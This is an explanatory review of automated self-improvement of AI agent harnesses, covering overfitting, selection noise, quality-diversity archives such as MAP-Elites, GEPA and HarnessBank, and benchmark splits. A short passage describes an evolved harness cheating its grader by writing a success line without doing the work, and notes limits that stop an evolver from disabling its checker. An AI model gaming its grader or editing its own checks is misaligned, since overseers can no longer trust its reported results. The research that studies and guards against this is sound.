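# Quality-diversity search and overfitting in the automated self-improvement of AI agents

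## Background: how AI agents are improved automatically, and how the search can overfit

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, calling other programs, and trying again when something fails. Researchers have begun to improve that software automatically. A model analyzes the agent's failures and rewrites parts of the software, and a search procedure keeps the rewrites that raise the agent's score on a set of practice tasks. Such a search can overfit, producing an agent that is fitted to peculiarities of the practice tasks and little better at anything else. Quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computation, keeps a varied collection of good candidates rather than only the best one. Some researchers argue that this variety limits overfitting.

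### Agents and harnesses

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of agent research, describes it as stateless, meaning that it has no lasting memory, and as unable to perceive or change anything outside the conversation. An agent gets around these limits by running the model in a loop. In a hypothetical agent that repairs spreadsheets, the software gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a command to open the file, the software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model picks its next step from the updated input. The loop continues until the model declares the job done or reaches a limit. The agent's memory is text that the software stores and later feeds back to the model.

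The harness is everything in an agent except the model: the prompts (standing instructions), supplied knowledge, tools, memory, settings, and the control code that determines when to call the model and when to stop. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into seven kinds of component, each with its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model and its surroundings), skills (written procedures for a type of job), sub-agent configuration, and long-term memory. Other work edits much less of the harness. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes only a single skill document.

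An agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. People who want a better agent often cannot change the weights, because the company that owns them may only rent out access or because retraining may cost too much. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness is then often the only thing left to change. Changing the harness can substantially change the capabilities the same model shows, according to *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026). Because a harness consists of text and code, a person can read an edit, undo it, or try it on another model.

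Until recently, developers did this work by hand. They read the records of failed attempts, looked for recurring mistakes, and revised a prompt or a tool. Lin and colleagues describe this routine as expensive, hard to scale and too slow to keep up with new models. Harness evolution automates it without changing the model's weights.

### One round of the search

Harness evolution has two roles, which can be filled by the same model or by different ones. The task agent is the model and harness that attempt the tasks. The evolver is the model that reads the task agent's failures and proposes changes to its harness. Papers also call the evolver the proposer, the optimizer or the meta agent. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in both roles. Luo and colleagues paired a fairly small open-weight task model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a stronger evolver, Claude Opus 4.8.

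Each round starts when the task agent attempts every practice task, often more than once. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. A grader, usually a program with fixed tests, then scores the attempt. For example, the spreadsheet agent might repair 30 out of 50 files.

The evolver then looks through the trajectories for recurring causes of failure. The trajectories of one round can run to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), so Lin and colleagues have a separate debugging agent write a report on each task and a summary of all the reports. The evolver might find, for example, that in eight of the 20 failed repairs the agent reported success without reopening the file to check.

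The evolver now writes edits. It might add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to reopen the file, or write control code that reopens the file automatically and shows the model the result before marking the job as finished. In the system of Lin and colleagues, each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it should fix and which it might break. Luo and colleagues have the evolver design three or four candidates a round, which they can switch on or off separately.

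Scoring the candidates takes the most compute, since each one has to attempt the tasks. Luo and colleagues first run each candidate once on roughly 15 to 30 tasks, discard those that clearly do poorly, and run the rest three times on the full set.

The methods then differ in what they keep. Lin and colleagues compare each edit's prediction with the next round's results and revert the edits that did not work. Yang and colleagues accept an edit only if it raises the score on a separate group of tasks, and they store rejected edits so that the evolver can avoid proposing them again. A single-lineage search keeps and edits only the current best harness, while a search with an archive stores many earlier candidates and can build on any of them. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds. Luo and colleagues allow up to 20 but stop earlier if ten rounds in a row produce nothing better than the original harness.

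A little notation makes the goal of all this exact. Write M for the frozen model and H for the harness, so that M and H together are the agent. Let D be a set of tasks, |D| the number of tasks in it, and r(x, H) the score that the agent with harness H would average on task x over very many attempts, between 0 and 1. The average score of the harness on the set is then

U(H; D) = (1/|D|) × the sum of r(x, H) over all tasks x in D.

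When each task is scored as either solved or unsolved, U is the expected share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt, a measure known as pass@1. For the spreadsheet agent, U is about 0.6. Researchers can't observe U directly because a model's output varies from run to run and they can run only a few attempts per task, so the search uses an estimate, Û.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop, in which the search returns the harness that scored highest on the practice tasks among all those it tried. Users want a harness with a high U on their future tasks, which the search has no access to.

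### Three kinds of task set

To find out whether an improvement carries over, researchers divide their tasks. The search set holds the tasks whose results guide the evolver's proposals and the selection of candidates, and many papers call it the training set. In the invented example it is the 50 spreadsheets. A validation set holds separate tasks used to choose among candidates, during the search or at its end. A held-out test holds tasks that play no part in proposing edits or in choosing between them. (A sealed test is a held-out test that the search cannot reach and that researchers score once, after every choice is final.)

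*SkillOpt* states the division most clearly, using one group of tasks to supply experience, another to decide which edits to accept, and a third only for the final report. The paper also shows that the terms can be ambiguous, because it calls the score used to accept edits a "held-out validation score". The tasks behind that score are not held out in the stricter sense. Each time the search uses them, a little information about them leaks into the choice, and after enough choices the winner's validation score also overstates its performance.

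The task sets can be small. For LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, Ding and colleagues reused the split from *SkillOpt*, which has 35 search tasks, 18 validation tasks and 124 test tasks. One more correct answer on the validation tasks raises the validation score by more than five percentage points.

Researchers do not always separate the tasks used for the search from those used for the final score. Lin and colleagues ran their search on all 89 tasks of one benchmark and reported their main score on the same tasks, although they also tested the finished harness on a second benchmark and with other models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object to reporting final scores on the benchmark that guided the search, because this breaks the usual rule of keeping training and test data separate.

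Keeping search tasks and test tasks separate within one benchmark solves only part of the problem. Ding and colleagues note that both sets of tasks may have been built in the same way, with the same quirks. A held-out test will therefore expose a harness that has memorised the answers to particular search tasks, but not one that relies on a quirk found throughout the benchmark. This is a reason to test on other benchmarks too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) does so, combining held-out tasks from each benchmark with five benchmarks that the first stage of evolution never used.

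### Overfitting and what resembles it

Overfitting is gain on the search set that comes from features of those tasks or that benchmark and disappears where those features are absent. Suppose the maker of the spreadsheet benchmark planted all the errors with a script that always put them in column F. Based on this pattern, the evolver adds "check column F first" to the prompt. The agent now repairs 42 of the 50 files, and about 42 again on a rerun, but the gain disappears on spreadsheets from a real accounts department.

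Ding and colleagues similarly count a mechanism as overfitting when it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set and does not make the agent better at the intended task more generally. Applying this definition takes some judgement about what the intended task is. For example, if the agent will only ever work for one firm, and that firm's accounting software really corrupts column F, the rule about column F is useful knowledge.

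A gain that is smaller on the test than on the search set suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it. The test tasks may be harder or leave less room for improvement, or part of the original gain may have been luck. Suppose the evolver proposes 40 edits that change nothing of substance. The 40 candidates will still get different scores because the model's output varies. Most might repair about 30 files and the luckiest 36, in which case the search keeps the luckiest and records a gain of six files. The part of a winner's score that is due to luck is called selection noise. In the notation above, Û is higher than U on the same tasks, whereas in the column F example Û was accurate and U differed between the two sets of tasks. Running the winner again on the search set distinguishes the two cases, because only a gain like the one from column F will recur.

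Cheating the grader is a separate problem. For example, if the grader only checks a log file for the line "all errors fixed", the evolved harness could write that line without touching the spreadsheet. With the column F rule, the agent at least repaired the 42 files, but here it repairs none and will still pass any held-out test that uses the same grader. Lin and colleagues guard against this by letting the evolver write only to the harness, so it cannot disable the program that checks the answers, swap in another model or raise the model's reasoning budget.

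An evolved harness can also spend more computation on each task, which researchers call test-time scaling. Wang and colleagues distinguish two main forms of it, parallel sampling, in which the model makes several independent attempts and a rule picks one, and sequential refinement, in which each attempt revises the one before. For example, an evolved spreadsheet harness might repair every file five times and submit the version that appears most often. If this raises the score, the gain may well carry over to new spreadsheets, so it is not overfitting. But each repair now takes five times as much computation, and running the original harness five times and taking a vote would have given the same gain without any search. To detect this, researchers can give the original harness the same amount of computation as the evolved one and compare their scores.

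A single evolved harness can owe its score to several of these at once, along with some real improvement.

### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this research.

- Terminal-Bench consists of jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer terminal. Version 2 has 89 tasks, and version 2.1 repairs 28 of them.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which the agent must change a project's code to resolve a reported issue.
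- AppWorld is a simulated world of apps and people, where the agent completes tasks by writing code that operates the apps.
- ALFWorld is a simulated household in text form, with tasks such as finding an object, heating or cleaning it, and putting it in the right place.
- LiveMath is short for LiveMathematicianBench, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions that He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMathematicianBench*, built from theorems in recent research papers. In some of the questions they replaced the correct option with a statement that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven, to stop models from finding the answer by elimination.

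### The question

Luo and colleagues describe two ways that a search can fail if it always follows the best score. After bolder edits fail, it can settle on a few safe ones, usually to the prompt. Its edits can also overfit the tasks they were tuned on. To address both problems, they use an archive that groups edits by the cause of failure they address and keeps the best edit for each cause. For example, an agent can make the mistake of stopping without checking the result on almost any task, so a fix for it should also help on tasks outside the search set.

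Candidates in such an archive are still selected by their scores on the same search tasks. "Looks in the wrong column first" also counts as a cause of failure, so the archive could keep the rule about column F under that heading. It is therefore unclear whether keeping a diverse archive makes improvements carry over to new tasks.

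## How a quality-diversity archive works

A single-lineage search discards every edit that lowers the score, so it has trouble with changes that help only in combination. Suppose the evolver makes the spreadsheet agent reopen the file after every repair. The agent catches more mistakes, but it also uses more commands and runs out of steps on large files, so its score drops. The search discards the edit and never tries it with a higher step limit, a combination that would have worked well.

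### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve designs by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results, call such problems deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare them to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they have to push further in first. Lehman and Stanley use the term stepping stones for intermediate results that may look bad but lead to something good.

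They demonstrated the problem by evolving small neural networks to steer a robot through a simulated maze. A robot's score depended on its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the run, with closer robots scoring higher. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends leading towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well but had to move away from the goal to get out. Selecting the highest-scoring robots as parents solved this maze in only 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 when parents were selected at random.

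Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the score and selects robots that behave differently from earlier ones. They described a robot's behaviour by the place where it finished, and measured its novelty as

ρ(x) = (1/k) × the sum of dist(x, μᵢ) over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ of x.

Here dist is the difference in behaviour between two robots. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. A robot that finishes in a crowded corner has a low ρ, and one that reaches an unvisited part of the maze has a high ρ and becomes a parent. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after trying about 35,000 robots on average.

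Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could now be novel by wandering to a new spot outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for score-based search. AI agents have many similar ways to be novel without getting better at their jobs, such as wording their messages differently. The maze experiments also didn't test for overfitting, because a run succeeded if a robot reached the goal of the same maze in which it had evolved.

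### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity methods do use the score, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly. The best known is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail.

The user supplies two functions. One, f(x), scores a candidate x. The other, b(x), is the descriptor, which returns a short list of measurements such as a robot's height and weight. The user divides the range of each measurement into intervals, and each combination of intervals is a cell. If the score is speed, the archive will hold the fastest tall, heavy robot found, the fastest short, light one, and so on.

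1. Generate some random candidates, measure their scores and descriptors, and file the best one for each cell as its elite.
2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with the same probability, and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy, or combine it with a copy of another elite.
4. Measure the new candidate's score and descriptor.
5. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty or its elite has a lower score, store the newcomer there and delete any previous elite. Otherwise discard the newcomer.
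6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the whole archive.

A low-scoring elite becomes a parent as often as the best candidate in the archive, and its offspring may belong in a different cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites and found that their lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. This supports the idea that elites in one cell serve as stepping stones to another.

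The task in the same experiment was to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. MAP-Elites found better individual networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm with the same number of evaluations, even though the conventional algorithm searched only for the single best network. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary, but later work is consistent with them. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) tested a related method on four simulated robot tasks and found that it outperformed all the traditional optimisers in the comparison. The method learns its descriptors from the robot's sensor data, so nobody has to design them.

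To measure a whole archive, researchers often use the QD-score. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it for an archive with t cells as

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ,

where Qᵢ is the highest score found in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty. The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one. As Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, point out, it can never fall, because a newcomer replaces an elite only by beating it. (This assumes that no score is negative.) A rising QD-score is therefore weak evidence that a search is going well.

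### A worked example

Suppose the archive for the spreadsheet agent has two descriptors. One is the average number of commands per file, either up to 10 or more than 10. The other is how many times the agent usually reopens a file to check it: never, once, or at least twice. This gives a grid of 2 × 3 cells. The score is the number of files repaired out of 50, and we assume for now that luck doesn't affect it.

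The original harness, A, repairs 30 files. B has a clearer prompt. C reopens the file after every repair and runs out of steps on large files. E is C with a higher step limit. D checks each file once at the end, and F is a reworded version of D.

| Candidate | Edited from | Commands | Reopens file | Score | Elites afterwards | QD-score | Single-lineage search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
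| A | – | up to 10 | never | 30 | A | 30 | A |
| B | A | up to 10 | never | 33 | B | 33 | B |
| C | B | more than 10 | twice or more | 27 | B, C | 60 | B |
| D | B | up to 10 | once | 32 | B, C, D | 92 | B |
| E | C | more than 10 | twice or more | 38 | B, D, E | 103 | B |
| F | D | up to 10 | once | 31 | B, D, E | 103 | B |

The final archive looks like this:

| | Never reopens | Reopens once | Reopens twice or more |
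|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 commands | B (33) | D (32) | empty |
| More than 10 commands | empty | empty | E (38) |

The archive keeps C despite its low score because C's cell was empty, so the evolver can later turn C into E. A single-lineage search would accept E if it were generated, but it would have deleted C two rounds earlier and spent this round on another edit of B. It could still reach E by making both changes to B at once. A language model that can identify why C failed might well do that, so an archive may help less here than it does with random mutations.

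A seventh candidate, G, is B with the overfitted rule about column F from the earlier example. It repairs 42 files, replaces B and becomes the highest-scoring harness in the archive. The archive still contains E, which would do better on real spreadsheets, but users can't tell that from the scores. The top elite in a MAP-Elites archive is always the highest scorer among all the candidates tried. If users simply pick that one, the archive's diversity can affect which candidates the search discovers, but it gives no extra protection against choosing an overfitted one.

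### The choice of descriptor

C also stays in the archive because of the choice of descriptors. If the archive had sorted harnesses by the length of the agent's final message, C might have been placed in the same cell as B and discarded in favor of B.

Pugh and colleagues tested how much the choice of behavior description matters, using large mazes with several routes to the goal. Some versions of their search described a robot by its final position. Others recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. In both difficult mazes, searches guided by final position solved more of the maze than ordinary score-based search. Searches guided only by direction did worse than score-based search. A robot can work through every combination of directions without coming near the goal, so this kind of variety doesn't produce the intermediate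 solutions needed to reach it.

A full archive can still contain many poor solutions. On an easier maze, MAP-Elites guided by direction usually came close to the maximum QD-score, but in 3 of 20 runs it finished well below the maximum. In those runs it had filled all 1,024 cells, many of them with robots that drove around inside the dead end where they had started.

The cells do not need to be small. Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different resolutions over their hard maze, so that novelty search could tell two robots apart only if they finished in different squares. It solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations in all but 4 of 960 runs, and performance suffered noticeably only on the two coarsest grids. But when they described behaviour by the score itself, which lumps together robots at opposite ends of the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. This is encouraging for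 harness evolution, where each candidate costs so much to evaluate that an archive can have only a few cells. Those cells still have to separate the right things. (Luo and colleagues' labels for causes of failure, known as failure descriptors, are one attempt at this.)

### Lucky elites

Real scores depend partly on luck. Suppose that D would repair 30 files on average over many runs and F would repair 34. In their only runs, D repaired 32 and F repaired 31, so the archive kept D and deleted F, the better harness. MAP-Elites never re-evaluates an elite, so a lucky one keeps its recorded score, and every later candidate in that cell has to beat a score that the elite itself could not reliably repeat.

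Luck can also affect the descriptor, as *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains. A harness that normally takes 9 commands per file may take 11 in one evaluation and end up in the wrong row of the grid. If its new cell is empty, the archive keeps it whatever its score. An archive can therefore look better and more varied than it is. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) attributes the problem to elitism, the rule that each cell always keeps its top scorer.

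Robotics researchers have developed several remedies. The simplest is to evaluate each candidate several times before placing it in the archive and to use the average score and descriptor. This multiplies the computation the search needs, so other versions vary the number of repeats from candidate to candidate. A method called Deep-Grid does without repeats. It stores several candidates in each cell and lets new ones replace them, so one lucky result can't block a cell forever.

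*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) compared such methods on two simulated walking robots, using a Reproducibility-Score that measures how consistently the selected candidates behave when rerun. A method that keeps re-evaluating the archive's elites scored significantly higher than plain MAP-Elites on both robots. Deep-Grid did too, except in one setting. Repeating each newcomer's evaluation did not raise the score. According to the paper, this method probably found more reproducible candidates but fewer of them, because the repeats left fewer evaluations for exploration.

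Researchers can also correct an archive after the search. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) distinguish the "illusory" archive, which holds the scores and cells recorded during the search, from the corrected archive, made by evaluating every elite many times and filing it by its average behaviour. Their algorithm, ARIA, tries to repair the elites. It makes slightly altered copies of each elite and ranks them, placing those that land in the intended cell first, in order of score, and the rest after them, in order of closeness to the cell's centre. It moves the elite towards the better copies and repeats the process many times. It then uses the repaired elites as starting points for filling empty cells. Grillotti and colleagues report that ARIA improved the quality and coverage of archives by at least 50%.

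The corrected archive is fairly easy to use in harness evolution, since it only requires running the final elites again. The more intensive methods would take a lot of compute. One robotics method evaluates every new candidate 30 times, which is feasible in a fast simulator, whereas Luo and colleagues stop at three full runs. ARIA also relies on tiny numerical changes to a neural network, which have no direct equivalent in text or code.

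None of these methods would remove the column F harness from the archive, because its high score is reproducible.

### Archives in which a language model does the mutating

In the robot experiments, a mutation is a random change, such as one to the strength of a connection in a neural network. Random changes to a program or prompt would usually break it, but a language model can read the parent and write a sensible variation. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, combines mutation by a language model with a MAP-Elites archive.

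In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used OpenEvolve to improve a heuristic, the part of planning software that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. A good heuristic either leads the planner to the goal after examining few situations or makes its estimates very quickly, and it is hard to do both. Gestrin and Seipp used these two qualities as the descriptors and sorted the programs into a 4 × 4 grid.

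OpenEvolve does not need fixed boundaries between cells. With C cells along one axis, it files a program with the measured value v in cell

⌊C × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)⌋,

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values seen so far and the brackets mean rounding down. Say there are four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and speeds so far range from 0 to 1,000 estimates per second. A program with a speed of 600 belongs in cell 2. If a later program reaches 3,000, the same speed of 600 corresponds to cell 0, together with everything else below 750. The user doesn't have to guess the range in advance, but one extreme program can force most of the others to compete for the same cell.

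The archive is also divided into several islands, which are separate grids that evolve side by side. Gestrin and Seipp used three. Each new program stays on its parent's island, and every ten iterations the best programs migrate to other islands. This is meant to let different styles of solution develop before they mix. Gestrin and Seipp did not test other numbers of islands, so it is unclear how much the islands helped.

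The largest departure from classic MAP-Elites is that Gestrin and Seipp's prompt included the three best programs on the island, with their scores and descriptors, as well as the parent. The model can combine ideas from all of them, a more intelligent version of the crossover in step 3. But sharing the best programs also weakens the separation between cells. In MAP-Elites without crossover, a lucky or overfitted elite influences only its own descendants. Here, a harness like G could appear in the prompt whichever parent the search drew, and its rule about column F could spread to every cell on the island.

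Language models can also target a particular cell. Mouret and Clune noted that MAP-Elites cannot search directly for a candidate with a given descriptor, because nobody knows beforehand where a mutated design will land. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) gets around this in an archive that sorts mathematics problems for training a language model by their setting. The system finds a setting with weak problems and asks the model to rewrite a good problem from elsewhere to fit it. In one case, a question about fog covering a city became one about a scientific experiment, with the same numbers and answer. The model sometimes introduces errors, which can build up over generations, so the system picks heavily rewritten problems as parents less often and regularly replaces a small fraction of the archive with clean originals.

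These searches try far fewer candidates than those in robotics. Each of Gestrin and Seipp's runs lasted 320 iterations, or fewer than seven for each of the 48 cells on the three islands, while Pugh and colleagues used up to a million evaluations per run. With so few attempts, the information that the archive wastes matters more. Chen and Cheng object that the archive discards a program that almost beats the elite, even if it contains a good idea, just as it discards a useless one.

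Gestrin and Seipp tested their best heuristic on eight kinds of planning problem that the search had not used, and it solved more tasks than the strongest human-designed heuristic in their comparison. This shows that a search with such an archive can produce improvements that carry over to new kinds of problem, but not that the archive was the reason, because they varied only the starting program and how much reasoning the models did between runs.

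### Convergence proofs

There is no general proof that a quality-diversity archive ends up with a useful set of solutions. Sengupta (2026) says this in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, even though the agent system in that paper stores libraries of reusable procedures in a MAP-Elites archive. Sengupta adds that the archive's final state need not be meaningful when the agent generates the material it learns from, as it does in that system.

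Narrower proofs do exist. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) analyses how long a simple version of MAP-Elites takes on problems such as maximising a function of a string of bits. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) prove that MAP-Elites has an advantage on two classes of problem over a conventional evolutionary algorithm that looks only for better scores. One is set cover, where the task is to choose the group of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. MAP-Elites gets about as close to the best solution as any algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee, while the conventional algorithm needs exponential time on some instances.

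These results confirm that diversity can help a search escape dead ends. However, they apply to problems where each candidate's score can be calculated exactly and is what the user wants to maximise, and harness evolution meets neither condition.

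## What the archive is sorted by: behaviour, tasks solved or causes of failure

Each candidate in an archive competes only with others in the same cell, so the descriptor used to assign cells determines which ideas survive. Researchers have sorted prompts, programs and harnesses by how they behave, which tasks they solve, and which cause of failure they fix. The argument that an archive limits overfitting mostly concerns archives sorted by cause of failure.

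### Behaviour

When Gestrin and Seipp evolved planning heuristics, a program measured both descriptors while each heuristic worked. Suppose that heuristic h solves a planning task after making e estimates of the distance to the goal, which takes t seconds, and that FF, a strong heuristic designed by people, needs e_FF estimates for the same task. Then

evals(h) = the average of e / e_FF over the search tasks,

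speed(h) = the average of e / t over the search tasks.

A heuristic with a low evals(h) is well informed, meaning it leads the planner to the goal after few estimates. Dividing by FF's count keeps the hardest tasks from dominating the average. Gestrin and Seipp chose two descriptors because they thought a single score would commit the search too early to one trade-off between good guidance and speed.

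A heuristic that fails a task has no final count, so each failure enters the first average as 10 and the second as 0. The descriptors therefore depend partly on success. For example, a heuristic that needs half as many estimates as FF on nine tasks out of ten and fails the tenth has a first average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45, so the archive classes it as less informed than FF.

Measured behaviours don't need interpreting, but someone has to know in advance which ones matter. Guidance and speed are natural choices for planning heuristics. For an agent that repairs spreadsheets, the number of commands per file is easy to count but may have little to do with why a change works. A harness that relies on the rule about column F can use the same number of commands as one that finds errors in any column.

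### Tasks solved

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, sort candidates by the tasks on which they do best. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites the prompts of a system that may call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each step. It divides the available tasks into feedback tasks, which the evolver learns from, and selection tasks, which serve as a validation set. Each round has four steps:

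1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback tasks. The evolver reads the transcripts, along with comments such as compiler errors, and rewrites one prompt.
3. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it if the score has not improved.
4. Otherwise, run it on every selection task and add it to the pool.

To choose a parent, GEPA finds the highest score that any candidate has reached on each selection task and lists the candidates that reached it. It then removes dominated candidates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every selection task and better on at least one. Each remaining candidate x becomes the parent with probability

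f(x) / (the sum of f over all remaining candidates),

where f(x) is the number of selection tasks on which x has the best score or ties for it.

Here is a small example with three versions of the spreadsheet agent and five selection tasks:

| Candidate | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | File 5 | Files repaired | Chance of becoming parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 | 4/5 |
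| Q | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| R | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 1/5 |

A search that always edits the best candidate would edit only P. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of top scorers, would keep P and Q if it had two places. GEPA does not choose Q as a parent, because P can do everything Q can, but it sometimes edits R, the only version that can repair file 5. *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method, notes that this pruning affects only the choice of parents, so Q stays in the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection tasks, which here is P.

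Each selection task works somewhat like a cell, except that one candidate can occupy many cells and several candidates can share one. This way of sorting needs no labels and no theory of what makes candidates different. It also seems to help the search. Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents on four benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average test score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate and 5.1 for beam search.

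GEPA as a whole has a more mixed record with a stronger model. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4 on banking tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2, using two harnesses for each. The agent's average score rose in two of the four runs and fell in the other two. They tested the method as a whole, so the results don't show whether the parent rule caused the drops.

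A weakness of this rule is that one lucky run can keep a specialist as a possible parent, unless another candidate comes to dominate it. GEPA scores each candidate only once on each selection task, so R might have been kept only because of a lucky run on file 5.

### Variety without cells

A search can also encourage variety without assigning candidates to cells. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that records each edit it has fully tested, with a short description, the type of edit, and the difference between the new agent's score and its parent's. A language model assigns the type from a list of six: prompt engineering, tool creation, memory, evaluation logic, self-modification and structural refactoring. These types describe what an edit changes but don't identify the failure it repairs.

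MetaShare enforces variety when it retrieves past changes for the evolver's prompt. It supplies up to five changes that raised the score and up to five that did worst, all tried on other parents. Among the successes, it takes the best of each type before adding a second of any type. It also groups changes with very similar text and code and prefers the best of each group. Every ten rounds, a model acting as an auditor looks for neglected types and tells the evolver to try one. The auditor receives the types of past changes, their score differences and the lines of code they added, after the system removes anything that would reveal the task.

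On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, removing the auditor lowered accuracy from 45% to 30%. Most of that difference arose because the auditor had prompted the evolver to switch the task agent to another model. With the model fixed, the auditor raised accuracy by about four percentage points. In another experiment, replacing the records of failed changes with shuffled ones of the same length lowered accuracy to 38%, so the evolver seems to use what the records contain.

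Bhutani and colleagues did not test the two retrieval rules separately or validate the type labels. Their search also used 60 of the 225 Polyglot tasks that count toward the final score. The results therefore give some evidence of how records and audits guide a search, but very little about whether variety at retrieval reduces overfitting.

### Archives of failures

Some quality-diversity archives store failures and are easy to confuse with archives that store repairs labelled by failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, a method that searches for simulated scenes in which a robot model fails. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that set some colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. A scene's score is the robot's failure rate over four attempts, but a scene where all four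 attempts fail scores zero. Zhao and colleagues want scenes that are hard but possible, because they then train the robot model on its own successful attempts.

The descriptor comes from the model's internal activity at the start of an attempt. Q-DEG compresses this activity to two numbers and uses them to place the scene in a 100 × 100 grid, so the archive collects scenes that the model represents differently.

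The training made the models more robust. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 61% success across the standard tasks and three sets of altered scenes. This rose to 79% after training with Q-DEG's scenes, compared with 65% after training with scenes from a search that only maximised failure. For another model, π0.5, Q-DEG's advantage over that search was under two points (81% against 79%). All three models that Zhao and colleagues tested became somewhat worse at the standard tasks.

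Variety is fairly directly connected to overfitting here, since a model trained on many kinds of scene has less opportunity to fit the peculiarities of a few. A harness search could do the same by generating spreadsheets with errors in many columns, so that the rule about column F would no longer raise the score. An archive of repairs doesn't change the spreadsheets, so Q-DEG's results are not evidence that such an archive limits overfitting.

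### HarnessBank's archive of repairs

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity*, gives the fullest account of an archive sorted by cause of failure. Each cell has two coordinates, WHERE an edit acts and WHY the evolver made it.

WHERE has four possible values. Prompt covers the system prompt, the instructions for each task and tool descriptions. Knowledge covers supplied skills and memory. Runtime covers tools and control code, and config covers numerical settings such as the maximum number of turns. A program determines the value from the files the edit changes, so the evolver cannot choose it freely.

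WHY is a cause of failure, such as "stops without checking the answer". The evolver infers these causes from failed runs and can add new ones at any time. Each new cause creates an empty cell, so the number of cells depends on how finely the evolver divides the failures. If it treats "does not check the answer" and "finishes too early" as separate causes, two very similar repairs can both stay in the archive.

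HarnessBank screens each new harness on a random subset of the search tasks before it can enter the archive. The screening checks that the test environment worked and that the new code ran, and tests whether the gain over the parent is statistically significant. Harnesses that pass then attempt every search task. Under the MAP-Elites rule, a new harness takes its cell in the archive if the cell is empty or holds a harness with a lower score on the search tasks.

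The screening changes the effect of this rule. HarnessBank would have rejected candidate C, the low scorer that led to E in the spreadsheet example, because it failed to beat its parent. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives a looser screening that drops only clearly worse harnesses, but it still requires a harness to beat the original on the full search set. C repaired 27 files and the original repaired 30, so C fails under both versions.

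In other searches, strict admission can exclude the best candidate. Wang and colleagues replayed the admission decisions of 16 searches under a stricter rule, which required a higher average score and allowed only small losses on tasks the agent could already do. The best candidate survived in 15 of the searches under the original rules but in only six under the stricter one. Their rule differs from HarnessBank's, so the size of the effect may differ too.

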